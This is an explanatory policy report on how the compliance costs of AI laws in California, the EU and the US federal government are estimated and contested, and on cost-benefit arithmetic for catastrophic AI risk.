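A compliance estimate starts with the number of companies a law covers, which depends on the law's thresholds. Analysts multiply that number by the hours of work each company will need and by an hourly wage, then add the fees of outside auditors. Some also estimate the sales companies would lose through delay. Officials in Europe and California have estimated the cost of AI rules this way. Critics have reached totals ten or more times higher, usually by changing one or two assumptions.

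### Hours, wages and the number of firms

The California Privacy Protection Agency enforces the state's consumer privacy law. In 2024 it drafted rules that would make businesses audit their cybersecurity, assess the risks of handling personal information, and let people opt out of some automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated the cost for the agency. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, set out their calculation for the risk assessments in AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025):

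1. After talking to people in the industry, the economists settled on 120 hours of work per business in the first year.
2. They averaged the hourly wages of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61) to get $56.40. That made $6,768 per business.
3. The privacy law covers 52,326 businesses, but nobody knew how many would need a risk assessment. If a quarter did, the total would be $89 million. If half did, it would be $177 million, and if all did, $354 million.
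4. They took the average of the three totals, $207 million, as the first-year cost, and assumed that each later year would cost 15 to 30 per cent of that.

A plain average of the three wages implies that lawyers do a third of the work. If they did all of it, the cost per business would be $12,073. The economists also assumed that businesses would use their own staff. If businesses instead hired outside cybersecurity consultants, at AEI's estimate of $148 an hour, the cost would be $17,760. The average of the three totals is correct only if about 58 per cent of businesses need an assessment, and the economists had no particular evidence for that share.

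For the rules on automated decisions, the economists expected programmers to need 240 to 360 hours per business, at $91.14 an hour. They extrapolated those hours from what experts had told them about the other rules.

An AEI analyst then asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate how long the work would take. One of the rules tested was a Biden-era Commerce Department proposal that would have required companies with the most advanced models to report to the department every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours per company if the rule covered 15 companies.

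| First-year hours per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 (with Grok) | 400–580 (with Claude) |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Federal reports on advanced models | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

AEI concluded that officials probably underestimate costs, especially in later years. The evidence for this is thin, because the chatbots' estimates differed by up to a factor of four and nobody compared them with the hours that real companies worked. For automated decisions, ChatGPT's range was mostly below the official range.

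The ten-year totals in the same article also look about ten times too high. AEI valued the official estimate for risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years, but $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each of the next nine add up to between $486 million and $765 million, even before discounting. AEI's total for automated decisions alone reached $28 billion, while the agency's ten-year figure for the whole package was $9.7 billion.

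### How California halved its estimate

The full package would have cost businesses about $3.5 billion in its first year, including $2 billion for cybersecurity audits. Behnke and colleagues entered that cost into a model of the state's economy. Because businesses invest less when their profits fall, the model projected that state output would initially drop by $27 billion and employment by 98,000 jobs. In later years, savings from reduced cybercrime would exceed the costs and the trend would reverse. Opponents could therefore cite the job losses from the same document that supporters cited for the later growth.

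In February 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the draft exceeded the agency's legal powers and interfered with the legislature's and governor's work on automated decisions (CalChamber, 2025). In May the agency removed the provisions on AI and cut back those on automated decisions. It projected that the new draft would reduce businesses' first-year costs by about $2.25 billion, or 64 per cent (National Law Review, 2025).

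The agency adopted the narrower version that summer. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025), the agency estimated the ten-year cost at $4.835 billion, down from $9.725 billion, and attributed the drop to the rules' smaller scope.

The agency's director compared the $4.8 billion cost with $282 billion of benefits over ten years, mostly from less crime, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The benefits are more than fifty times the costs, so it is hard to see why cost required narrowing the rules. The likely explanation is that the economists put a dollar value only on reduced cybercrime. They described the benefits of controlling automated decisions in words. Cutting the provisions on automated decisions therefore lowered the estimated cost and probably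 left most of the estimated dollar benefit in place.

### The AI Act and the €31 billion dispute

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a university place. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated costs per AI system, not per company. The Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies did the underlying study. They multiplied standard times for each task, taken from a German government table, by the average wage in the information and communication sector. They assumed a typical system cost €170,000 to develop.

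| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Data quality | €2,763 |
| Documentation | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |

The European Commission counted only the first three as costs to developers. It reasoned that developers would test their products' accuracy anyway, and that the businesses using the systems would pay for human oversight. It then took off about a third for work that companies already do, which left €6,000 to €7,000 per system, or roughly 4 per cent of the development cost.

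The European Commission based its total on the highest forecast of AI investment in the EU in 2025, €65 billion. Compliance would cost about €3 billion if the law covered every AI system, but the Commission expected it to cover only 5 to 15 per cent of them. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) therefore gives a cost of between €100 million and €500 million. Checks by outside assessors would add about €100 million.

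Three months later, Mueller (2021) estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, call "a high-profile US lobbyist".

Mueller used the same CEPS study. All five items in the table add up to €29,277, or 17 per cent of €170,000. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) says that Mueller probably applied this 17 per cent to all AI investment from 2021 to 2025. That was wrong because the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, and because most companies already do some of the work. Correcting only the first mistake, using the study's assumption that 10 per cent of systems are high-risk, cuts the €31 billion estimate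 to about €3 billion. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the costs were "largely overstated".

CEPS was right about the arithmetic, but the Commission's low total also depends on a guess that 10 per cent of AI systems would count as high-risk. In 2021 legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses, and the Commission acknowledged that it could not estimate the cost precisely. By its method, every extra 10 per cent of systems that count as high-risk adds about €300 million. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, doubted the 10 per cent figure because the draft defined high risk so broadly, and asked the Parliament for a substitute assessment. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's own quality-control body, also gave the Commission's impact assessment a negative opinion at one stage.

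The Commission left out an even larger item. The proposal required every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality-management system, a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. CEPS estimated setting one up from scratch would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said counting this cost would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had a quality-management system.

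In its assessment, the Commission defends that claim only for companies whose products need outside certification, such as makers of medical devices, and for sellers of remote biometric identification. Makers of exam-marking or recruitment software would check their own compliance, and a start-up making such software might well have no quality-management system. It would then have to spend more on setting one up than on the €170,000 product. If 1,000 companies (an invented number) were in that position, set-up alone would cost €193 million to €330 million, comparable to the Commission's total for the whole law.

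Industry estimates of what it costs to comply with the AI Act remain far above the official one. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, puts the cost at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That is slightly more than the Commission's own estimate for a law that would cover every AI system in the EU.

### What the digital omnibus would save

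In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package to simplify the AI Act and several other digital laws. The Commission claimed in *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) that the package could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It added that a new online identity tool for companies could save another €150 billion a year, though Eunews (2025) notes that this figure assumes "broad uptake".

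The estimate for the AI part was much smaller, between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) contains no full impact assessment, because the Commission regarded the amendments as technical and saw no alternatives worth comparing.

These savings are nearly as large as the upper end of the 2021 cost estimate for the entire law. The comparison isn't exact, because the omnibus also eased duties that the 2021 figure had not included, such as training staff to understand AI. Even so, technical amendments could hardly save that much if the whole Act cost only a few hundred million euros. The Commission either underestimated the cost in 2021 or overestimated the savings from the omnibus.

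The EU AI Omnibus became law on 27 July 2026. It postpones the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, but it "does not materially reduce the work required", according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

The adopted law also differs from the proposal the Commission costed. The Commission wanted to move the duty to promote AI literacy from companies to governments. The law instead keeps a softer version of that duty on companies, so they will not get some of the projected savings. But it takes machinery off the list of products that must meet the full high-risk rules, which should save machinery makers money. EU governments agreed their position on the data part of the package only on 21 October 2026 (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*), and they must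 still negotiate with the Parliament.

Postponing the rules saves nothing for a company that has already prepared for them. When the Commission consulted on the package, most of the campaign groups that replied opposed postponement and warned that it would send a bad signal to companies about to invest in compliance.

### Estimating the cost for frontier developers

None of the 2021 figures covers the models that worry safety researchers most, because the Commission estimated the cost of duties on high-risk applications. Parliament and the member states added duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, while negotiating the law.

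The Commission's method would not transfer easily to a model that costs €1 billion to train. The estimate would be €6,500 if the paperwork is the same for every model, and €40 million, or 4 per cent of the training cost, if it grows in proportion to the budget. The real cost presumably lies between these figures, but the higher one is about 6,000 times the lower.

The official analyses of California's SB 53 left out what developers would spend. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety framework costs $2 million a year and the yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028 costs another $3 million. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the $5 million total is less than 40 minutes of its sales. If the true cost were ten times higher, it would still be less than seven hours of sales.

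As with a compulsory wait, delay would cost far more than the compliance work. If an audit delayed a model by one week, and that model would have raised Anthropic's sales by 10 per cent, the company would lose about $129 million in revenue, 26 times the assumed cost of the framework and the audit. An estimate based on hours and wages can therefore leave out most of the cost to a frontier developer, even if those figures are accurate.

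### Companies that might close or leave

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that developers would stop working in California altogether. Their main economic evidence was Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), which the California Chamber of Commerce publicised in August 2024. The study predicts that "substantial portions" of the state's AI-related industries would close or move away. It does not estimate the cost of compliance or the probability that any company would leave, and it calls the potential loss difficult to quantify.

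The figures the study does include measure the tax revenue California has at stake. Workers in one "AI-related" industry paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax in 2023. But the industry code covers research in the physical, engineering and life sciences generally, apart from nanotechnology and biotechnology, and many of its 111,259 workers do not work on AI. California would lose $93 million a year if 5 per cent of that tax base left and $930 million if half left, but the study gives legislators no basis for judging which is more likely.

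Encina Advisors also described a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32 per cent, when the increase is about 132 per cent, and CalChamber Alert repeated the mistake. The study is dated 12 August, three days before the fiscal committee announced the amendments, so its prediction was about a stricter bill than the one the legislature passed.

Its better argument was about uncertainty over which companies the bill covered. It quoted the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz on whether the bill's $100 million threshold included data, researchers' salaries or earlier training runs. A start-up that could not tell might pay lawyers or avoid California, even if the law did not apply to it. An estimate that starts from the number of companies the law covers leaves out these costs.

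### Forecasts and what rules later cost

The best-known comparison of forecasts with later costs, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), looked at 28 older rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. Officials had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated that of only three. Among most of the rules, estimates of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, were too high about as often as too low.

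The two results are consistent because many rules achieved less than officials had predicted. If a rule removes half the expected pollution at the expected cost per tonne, both its total cost and its benefit are half the forecast. A total cost below the forecast is therefore poor evidence that a rule was good value. However, unit costs were consistently lower than forecast where a rule used economic incentives and let firms choose how to comply.

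Estimates of paperwork can also be too low or too high. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 federal estimates of the time that forms and reports would take. One was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours, according to AEI.

Companies often spend less on compliance than analysts expect because they learn to reuse templates, buy software that several firms share, and add new checks to tests they already run. The Commission allowed for a "steep learning curve" when it cut its estimate by a third, and California's economists assumed that later years would cost far less than the first. AI may lower costs further, since current models can draft much of the documentation and write much of the code for which California's economists budgeted hundreds of hours.

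Estimates based on hours and wages leave out other costs, such as the cost of postponing a product while waiting for guidance. In a 2025 consultation, 52 AI developers named uncertainty about the scope and rules of the AI Act as a major obstacle to compliance, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). The figures can also be biased, because companies that expect to be subject to a rule have reason to report high costs, and an agency that wants to issue it has reason to accept low ones.

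Forecasts of what AI laws will cost companies have been hard to test because the rules keep changing. California's agency rewrote its rules before businesses had spent a year complying with the first draft. The Commission and Mueller both forecast costs up to 2025, but the high-risk duties they were arguing about will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

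## Could a cost-benefit review stop a federal AI rule?

A cost-benefit review could stop a federal AI safety rule, but before 2025 such reviews rarely stopped a rule that the president wanted. The agency writes the analysis, other departments and OIRA comment on it, and judges may examine it if a company sues. President Trump has since added a cap on regulatory costs that does not count benefits, and that cap might be harder for a new AI rule to meet than a cost-benefit test.

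### How an agency writes the analysis

OIRA belongs to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which explained the procedure to independent commissions when they came under review. According to OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), the work runs roughly as follows:

1. The agency states the problem and explains why companies will not solve it themselves. For AI, it would probably argue that a developer pays for only part of the damage if somebody misuses its model. OMB expects analysts to measure this gap as well as assert it.
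2. Analysts describe the baseline, meaning what would happen without the rule. If developers would test their models anyway, the rule gets neither the cost of those tests nor the credit for them.
3. They estimate costs and benefits year by year for the rule and for stricter and looser alternatives.
4. The agency chooses the alternative with the highest net benefits, unless a statute requires something else.

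The agency has to estimate a rule's costs and benefits even when Congress requires the rule, as it did with train control. OMB wants the public to see what the rule will probably do, whether or not the estimates can change it.

OIRA then decides whether the rule is "significant". A rule can qualify by having a large effect on the economy or by raising a new legal or policy question, so OIRA could review almost any rule on frontier AI, though only the expensive ones need a full analysis. The agency sends OIRA a complete draft and allows up to 90 days for the review. OIRA shares the draft with other departments, White House policy councils and government lawyers, who check it against the law, the economics and the president's priorities.

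### The two versions of Circular A-4

OMB wrote Circular A-4, its guide to cost-benefit analysis, in 2003 and replaced it under President Biden in 2023 (OMB, *Circular No. A-4*, 2023). On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the new version and bring back the old one (Federal Register, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025), and OMB did so in February (Dudley, *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, 2025). Cordes, one of the eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still thinks the old guide needs updating, with some caveats (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026).

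| Question | 2003 version, in force again | 2023 version, revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 3 and 7 per cent | 2 per cent, falling to 1.1 per cent for effects after 2163 |
| Risk aversion | Assume that society is neutral towards risk, or explain why not | Analysts could add value for reducing risk |
| Benefits nobody can quantify | Describe them, and use break-even analysis if they are important | Much the same |
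| Harm outside the United States | Report it separately from the main estimate | Take a global view |
| Unlikely disasters | Multiply the harm by its probability | The same, with room for risk aversion |

The 2023 version dropped the 7 per cent discount rate to reflect newer economic research, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. A billion dollars of damage fifty years from now counts as about $372 million at 2 per cent, eleven times its value at 7 per cent. The same damage ten years from now counts as $820 million at 2 per cent and $508 million at 7 per cent, so the choice of rate matters much less. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect the danger within ten years. OMB's 2025 guidance also lets agencies show other rates alongside the standard two.

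Buying home insurance is a simple example of risk aversion. A family with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing a $300,000 house has an expected annual loss of $300, but it might be willing to pay $900 a year for insurance. An analyst who assumes risk neutrality would value the protection at $300, while one who follows the family's preferences could value it at up to $900. The same reasoning would raise the value of preventing a rare national disaster, though there is no market price for calculating the premium.

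Geographical scope could matter more for AI than either of these. OMB recommended a global view in both the draft and the final text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. If an AI disaster did $1 trillion of damage worldwide, a quarter of it in the United States, the main estimate under the 2003 version would include only $250 billion.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 requires a formal, quantified analysis of uncertainty for rules whose annual effects exceed $1 billion. It has no section on catastrophes, and Phillips-Robins proposed adding one in 2022. He also noted that some agencies ignore any risk below an arbitrary probability.

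### The agency itself

An agency could abandon a rule because its own economists found that it cost too much. The evidence suggests this is unusual, because staff often write the analysis after they have decided on the rule. EPA's analysis of lead in petrol was an exception and led to a stricter limit. Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock surveyed the research in 2008 and concluded that economic analysis rarely, if ever, dictates a decision, though it sometimes changes important details.

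Many cost-benefit analyses contain too few numbers to show whether a rule is worth having, so they cannot determine an agency's decision. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 37, or 22 per cent, quantified at least some costs and some benefits.

A broad rule on frontier AI would probably fall into that majority. Economists can calculate the effect of a gram of lead on a child's blood, but they have no comparable figure for the effect of a safety framework. An agency that wanted the rule could describe the benefits in words and add a break-even calculation. Livermore points out that nobody reviews a decision to do nothing, so an agency that did not want the rule would not have to write an analysis.

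### Other officials and lobbyists

Officials who oppose a rule can object to it during the OIRA review, either by attacking its cost estimate or on grounds unrelated to cost. Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, has described the office mainly as a collector of information from the rest of the executive branch, and named almost a dozen White House offices that influence regulation.

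The public may learn little about such disputes, as a rule on AI chips showed. The Commerce Department sent OIRA a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it fifteen days later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The draft would have required US approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the government's website gave no reason for the withdrawal. A former official told Reuters that it probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to lead the world in AI while protecting national security, according to Freifeld. Cost may have been part of that disagreement, since chip makers would have lost sales, but nobody has published evidence that it was the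 deciding factor.

OIRA holds calls with members of the public, including lobbyists, who ask to discuss a rule under review, and a company can use its call to present its own cost figures. Few outside groups have the economists to critique an agency's analysis in detail, but the largest AI companies could easily hire them.

### OIRA and the ten-for-one order

OIRA has the expertise to reject a weak analysis and the formal power to return a draft rule to the agency if the analysis is inadequate or doesn't justify the rule, but it seldom returns one. Dudley, who ran the office under President George W. Bush, reported in 2022 that agencies withdrew about 6 per cent of the rules they sent to OIRA, and that OIRA returned fewer than 1 per cent. Some of the withdrawn rules came back later in a different form, and agencies withdrew others for political reasons, so cost objections must have ended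 fewer than 6 per cent of the rules.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) more often asks for changes to a rule than blocks it. It has the most influence over narrow, technical rules with good data, where the figures may support a particular limit. It has less influence over broad rules, and little over any rule that the president wants soon. OIRA has only about fifty staff, and the president can dismiss its head.

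OIRA's strictness also varies between administrations. John Graham, who took over the office in 2001, returned 14 rules that year, whereas the Clinton administration had returned none in its later years. Graham and Noe (2026) still defend OIRA for considering the well-being of society as a whole. During the first Trump administration, by contrast, OIRA let through a proposal on car emissions that included a prediction that cheaper cars would leave fewer cars on the road. Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore criticised that analysis in 2020, comparing it to believing that the earth is flat.

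All of these figures come from before 2025. In the order that revived the old Circular A-4, President Trump also told agencies to identify at least ten regulations for repeal whenever they propose or issue a new one. The savings from the repeals must offset the new rule's costs. Starting in fiscal year 2026, OMB's director sets a limit on the total costs each agency may add, which can be negative, requiring the agency to reduce costs overall.

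The order limits the costs of rules without counting their benefits. In the invented Testing Act, the rule costs companies and the government $150 million a year. Suppose the tests prevented 60 per cent of the expected damage from grid attacks, saving $300 million a year. A cost-benefit analysis would then favour the rule by $150 million a year. The agency would still have to repeal other rules to offset whatever part of the cost OMB counted, and it would have to offset the same amount if the tests prevented nothing.

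An agency looking for savings may also repeal rules that were worth keeping. Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, argues that the administration's agencies seem blind to key benefits of the rules they are rolling back. Korte (2026), in *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*, reported in July that the administration planned 702 cuts to regulations.

An AI safety rule might escape the order in one of several ways:

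- The order does not cover regulations on national security or homeland security, and an agency could present a rule on AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons as one of these.
- OMB's director must exempt categories of rules that impose minimal costs.
- An agency may exceed its allowance if the law requires the rule or the director approves it in writing.

The exemptions help a rule that the White House favours much more than one it only tolerates. Trump's similar order in 2017, which required two repeals for each new rule, seems to have changed little. The Government Accountability Office looked at nine repeals or relaxations by five agencies and found that eight would probably have happened anyway. Three of the five agencies said they had not had to postpone any rules. But the Coast Guard gave lower priority to 13 projects, and the same could happen to a new AI rule with no strong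 sponsor.

On 17 April 2025, OMB gave the independent commissions, newly placed under OIRA review, four days to comply fully. They include the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and could write rules about what AI companies promise their customers, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which decided against filtered vents without OIRA review. The change matters less for frontier AI than it may seem, because the Commerce Department was already subject to review.

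### The courts

Companies and other opponents challenge most major rules in court. Agencies have traditionally won about 70 per cent of these cases, according to Revesz and Livermore. Courts can block the removal of rules as well as their introduction. By one count, the first Trump administration had lost nearly 90 per cent of its cases as of July 2019.

If every rule faced both hurdles at the traditional rates, about 66 per cent would survive (0.94 × 0.70). Cost analysis wouldn't cause all the failures, because most lawsuits concern the agency's legal powers or its procedure, such as whether it gave the public a proper chance to comment.

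When judges do examine an analysis, they mainly ask whether the agency gave a reason for each choice. Sunstein, who is also a law professor, has written that an agency would struggle to defend valuing a life at $1 million or $30 million, both far from the usual figure. If reasonable experts disagree, judges usually accept the agency's choice. They also tend to accept benefits that the agency has not quantified. In 2013 a trade association for investment funds complained that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had not estimated how much its data collection would help prevent a financial crisis. The federal appeals court in Washington replied that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable".

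That case is a useful precedent for AI, because many proposed AI rules also collect information to prevent a rare disaster. Sunstein goes further, arguing that a court should uphold a $600 million rule that reduces the risk of a financial crisis by an unknown amount, even if the agency has not done a break-even analysis.

Other judges have demanded more. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the same appeals court struck down a rule on shareholder elections because the Securities and Exchange Commission had not adequately assessed the rule's economic effects. The statute required the commission to consider efficiency and competition, so the wording of an AI law could decide how closely judges examine an agency's cost estimates. An agency also takes a legal risk if it refuses to consider cost at all, as *MetLife v. FSOC* showed.

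Courts' tolerance toward agencies can also work against safety rules. Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat a small and uncertain risk of disaster as zero. An agency that dismissed the danger from advanced AI in this way might also win in court, if it explained its reasoning.

In June 2024, the Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For forty years, the doctrine had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. The ruling left the "arbitrary or capricious" test for cost-benefit analysis in place, but judges who defer less to agencies on the law may come to defer less on the economics too.

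The change is a greater threat to AI rules that rest on old statutes. Under the separate "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to settle an issue of great economic and political importance. OIRA now considers that doctrine when it decides which rules to review. Opponents of an AI rule could therefore use a high cost estimate against it in court, as evidence that the question is major, even if the benefits were higher.

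### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed what came close to being the first general federal rule for frontier AI developers (Federal Register, 2024). It would have applied to anyone in the United States who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months, and to the owners of very large computing clusters.

The department would have answered each company's quarterly notice with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to reply. The questions would have covered training plans, protection against theft, and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters before it could stop.

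The department thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. It expected them to spend 5,000 hours a year but put no dollar value on that time. Those hours would cost $282,000 a year at the average wage that California's economists used for privacy paperwork, or about $503,000 at their hourly rate for lawyers. Even at the highest of the chatbot estimates that the American Enterprise Institute collected, the total for 15 companies would be about $1.7 million, less than 2 per cent of the level at which a rule needs a full impact analysis.

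OIRA nevertheless classed the proposal as significant, presumably because it was novel. The department gave no dollar figure for benefits, arguing instead that the government needed to know which models the defence industry could rely on, how well companies protected them, and whether they could help an enemy build weapons. A break-even calculation would have been easy to add. The reports would be worth their $503,000 annual cost if they cut the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster by about one in a million.

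The estimate counted the hours of paperwork but not the risk of a leak. The department called the information it would collect "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. A leak of one company's training plans could have cost that company far more than the paperwork.

The rule's legal basis was weaker than its economic case. President Biden had ordered the reports in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government study whether industry can supply the country's defence. This explains why the department wrote so much about military equipment in a rule that also dealt with AI safety tests. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would have decided whether the act allowed the government to require these reports, without deferring to the department's interpretation.

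No court had to decide, because the department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. The proposal had passed OIRA review, and the public had until 11 October 2024 to comment, less than four weeks before the presidential election. The Defense Production Act allowed but did not require the government to collect such information, so the new administration could drop the reports without first showing that their costs exceeded their benefits.

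## What does standard cost-benefit arithmetic say about catastrophic AI risk?

The Commerce Department's reporting rule would have paid for itself with a tiny cut in the risk of a disaster. Several economists and philosophers have applied similar arithmetic to disasters that could kill most of the population, with the same value of life that US agencies use. They conclude that governments should spend far more on prevention. The arithmetic strongly favours cheap rules, but the case is less clear for programmes that cost several per cent of national income and for rules that postpone AI's benefits.

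### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford University economist Charles Jones, models the risk that AI kills everyone. Jones starts with the usual $10 million value of a statistical life. At that value, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). Because the spending would protect the rest of people's lives, perhaps 40 years, they could spread the cost. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, Jones suggests that spending 5 to 10 per cent of income a year could be appropriate.

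Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of the population.

The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, but no programme could promise that, so the model also needs a measure of how well spending works. A typical person divides income between consumption and prevention for ten years, after which the disaster either happens or doesn't. The best level of spending is the point where one more dollar of prevention does as much good as one more dollar of consumption. Jones's main assumptions are:

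- Without any spending, there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. This is low compared with a survey of AI researchers, whose median answers were 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which cuts the total risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent.
- A life is worth about 180 years of average consumption, which is $10 million divided by $56,000.
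- Future generations count for nothing.

With these numbers, Jones finds that the United States should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5 per cent | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2 per cent | 23.2% |
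| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1 per cent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones said in the interview that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

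However, the baseline result fails a simple check in dollars. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP would cost each American about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over the decade. It would cut each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to have a units error, because its equations count ten years of the spending's effect but only one year of its cost.

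If the cost covers all ten years, Jones's baseline assumptions justify no spending, because even the first dollars, which do the most good, would return about 40 cents each. But if the risk were 5 per cent, the lower of the researchers' two median answers, the first dollars would return about $2 each, and the best level of spending would be roughly 8 per cent of GDP a year. The case for very large programmes therefore depends on a risk well above Jones's cautious 1 per cent, or on prevention that works much better than he assumed.

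Prevention could easily work better than Jones assumes, at least at first. The assumption is about spending a whole year's GDP, and nobody has evidence on what even a hundredth of that would achieve. Spending 1 per cent of GDP a year for ten years would cost each person about $8,500, so it would break even if it cut the risk of death by 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1 per cent risk.

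Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculated what an ideal government would pay to be certain of avoiding an AI catastrophe. Even with the very low probabilities they attribute to Yann LeCun, an AI researcher sceptical of such dangers, it would pay at least 10 per cent of consumption every year. Because this amount would buy complete safety, it is an upper limit on what a partly effective programme would be worth.

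### Shulman and Thornley's argument from present lives

Longtermists argue for preventing catastrophes by pointing to the enormous number of future people who would never live if humanity died out. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that democratic governments can't base policy on this argument, because many voters don't regard the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss. The argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk.

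Shulman and Thornley therefore count only the present generation. They estimate an American's risk of dying in a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people:

1. They take the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war.
2. Together these give at least a 17 per cent chance of a catastrophe in the century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant.
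3. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9. That makes the risk about 1.03 per cent.
4. About 6 per cent of Americans will die of something else during the decade, which leaves a risk of about 1 per cent.

An American's estimated risk of dying in a catastrophe, about 1%, is around ten times their risk of dying in a car accident over the same period. AI accounts for a little over half of the catastrophic risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, measures that cut the total risk by a tenth would be worth $10,000 per person, or about $3.4 trillion for 340 million Americans.

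This argument would fit the version of Circular A-4 now in force because it counts only American lives and covers only ten years, so the discount rate makes little difference. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on the argument would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy would. They would leave longtermists to persuade the public to pay for extra measures that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

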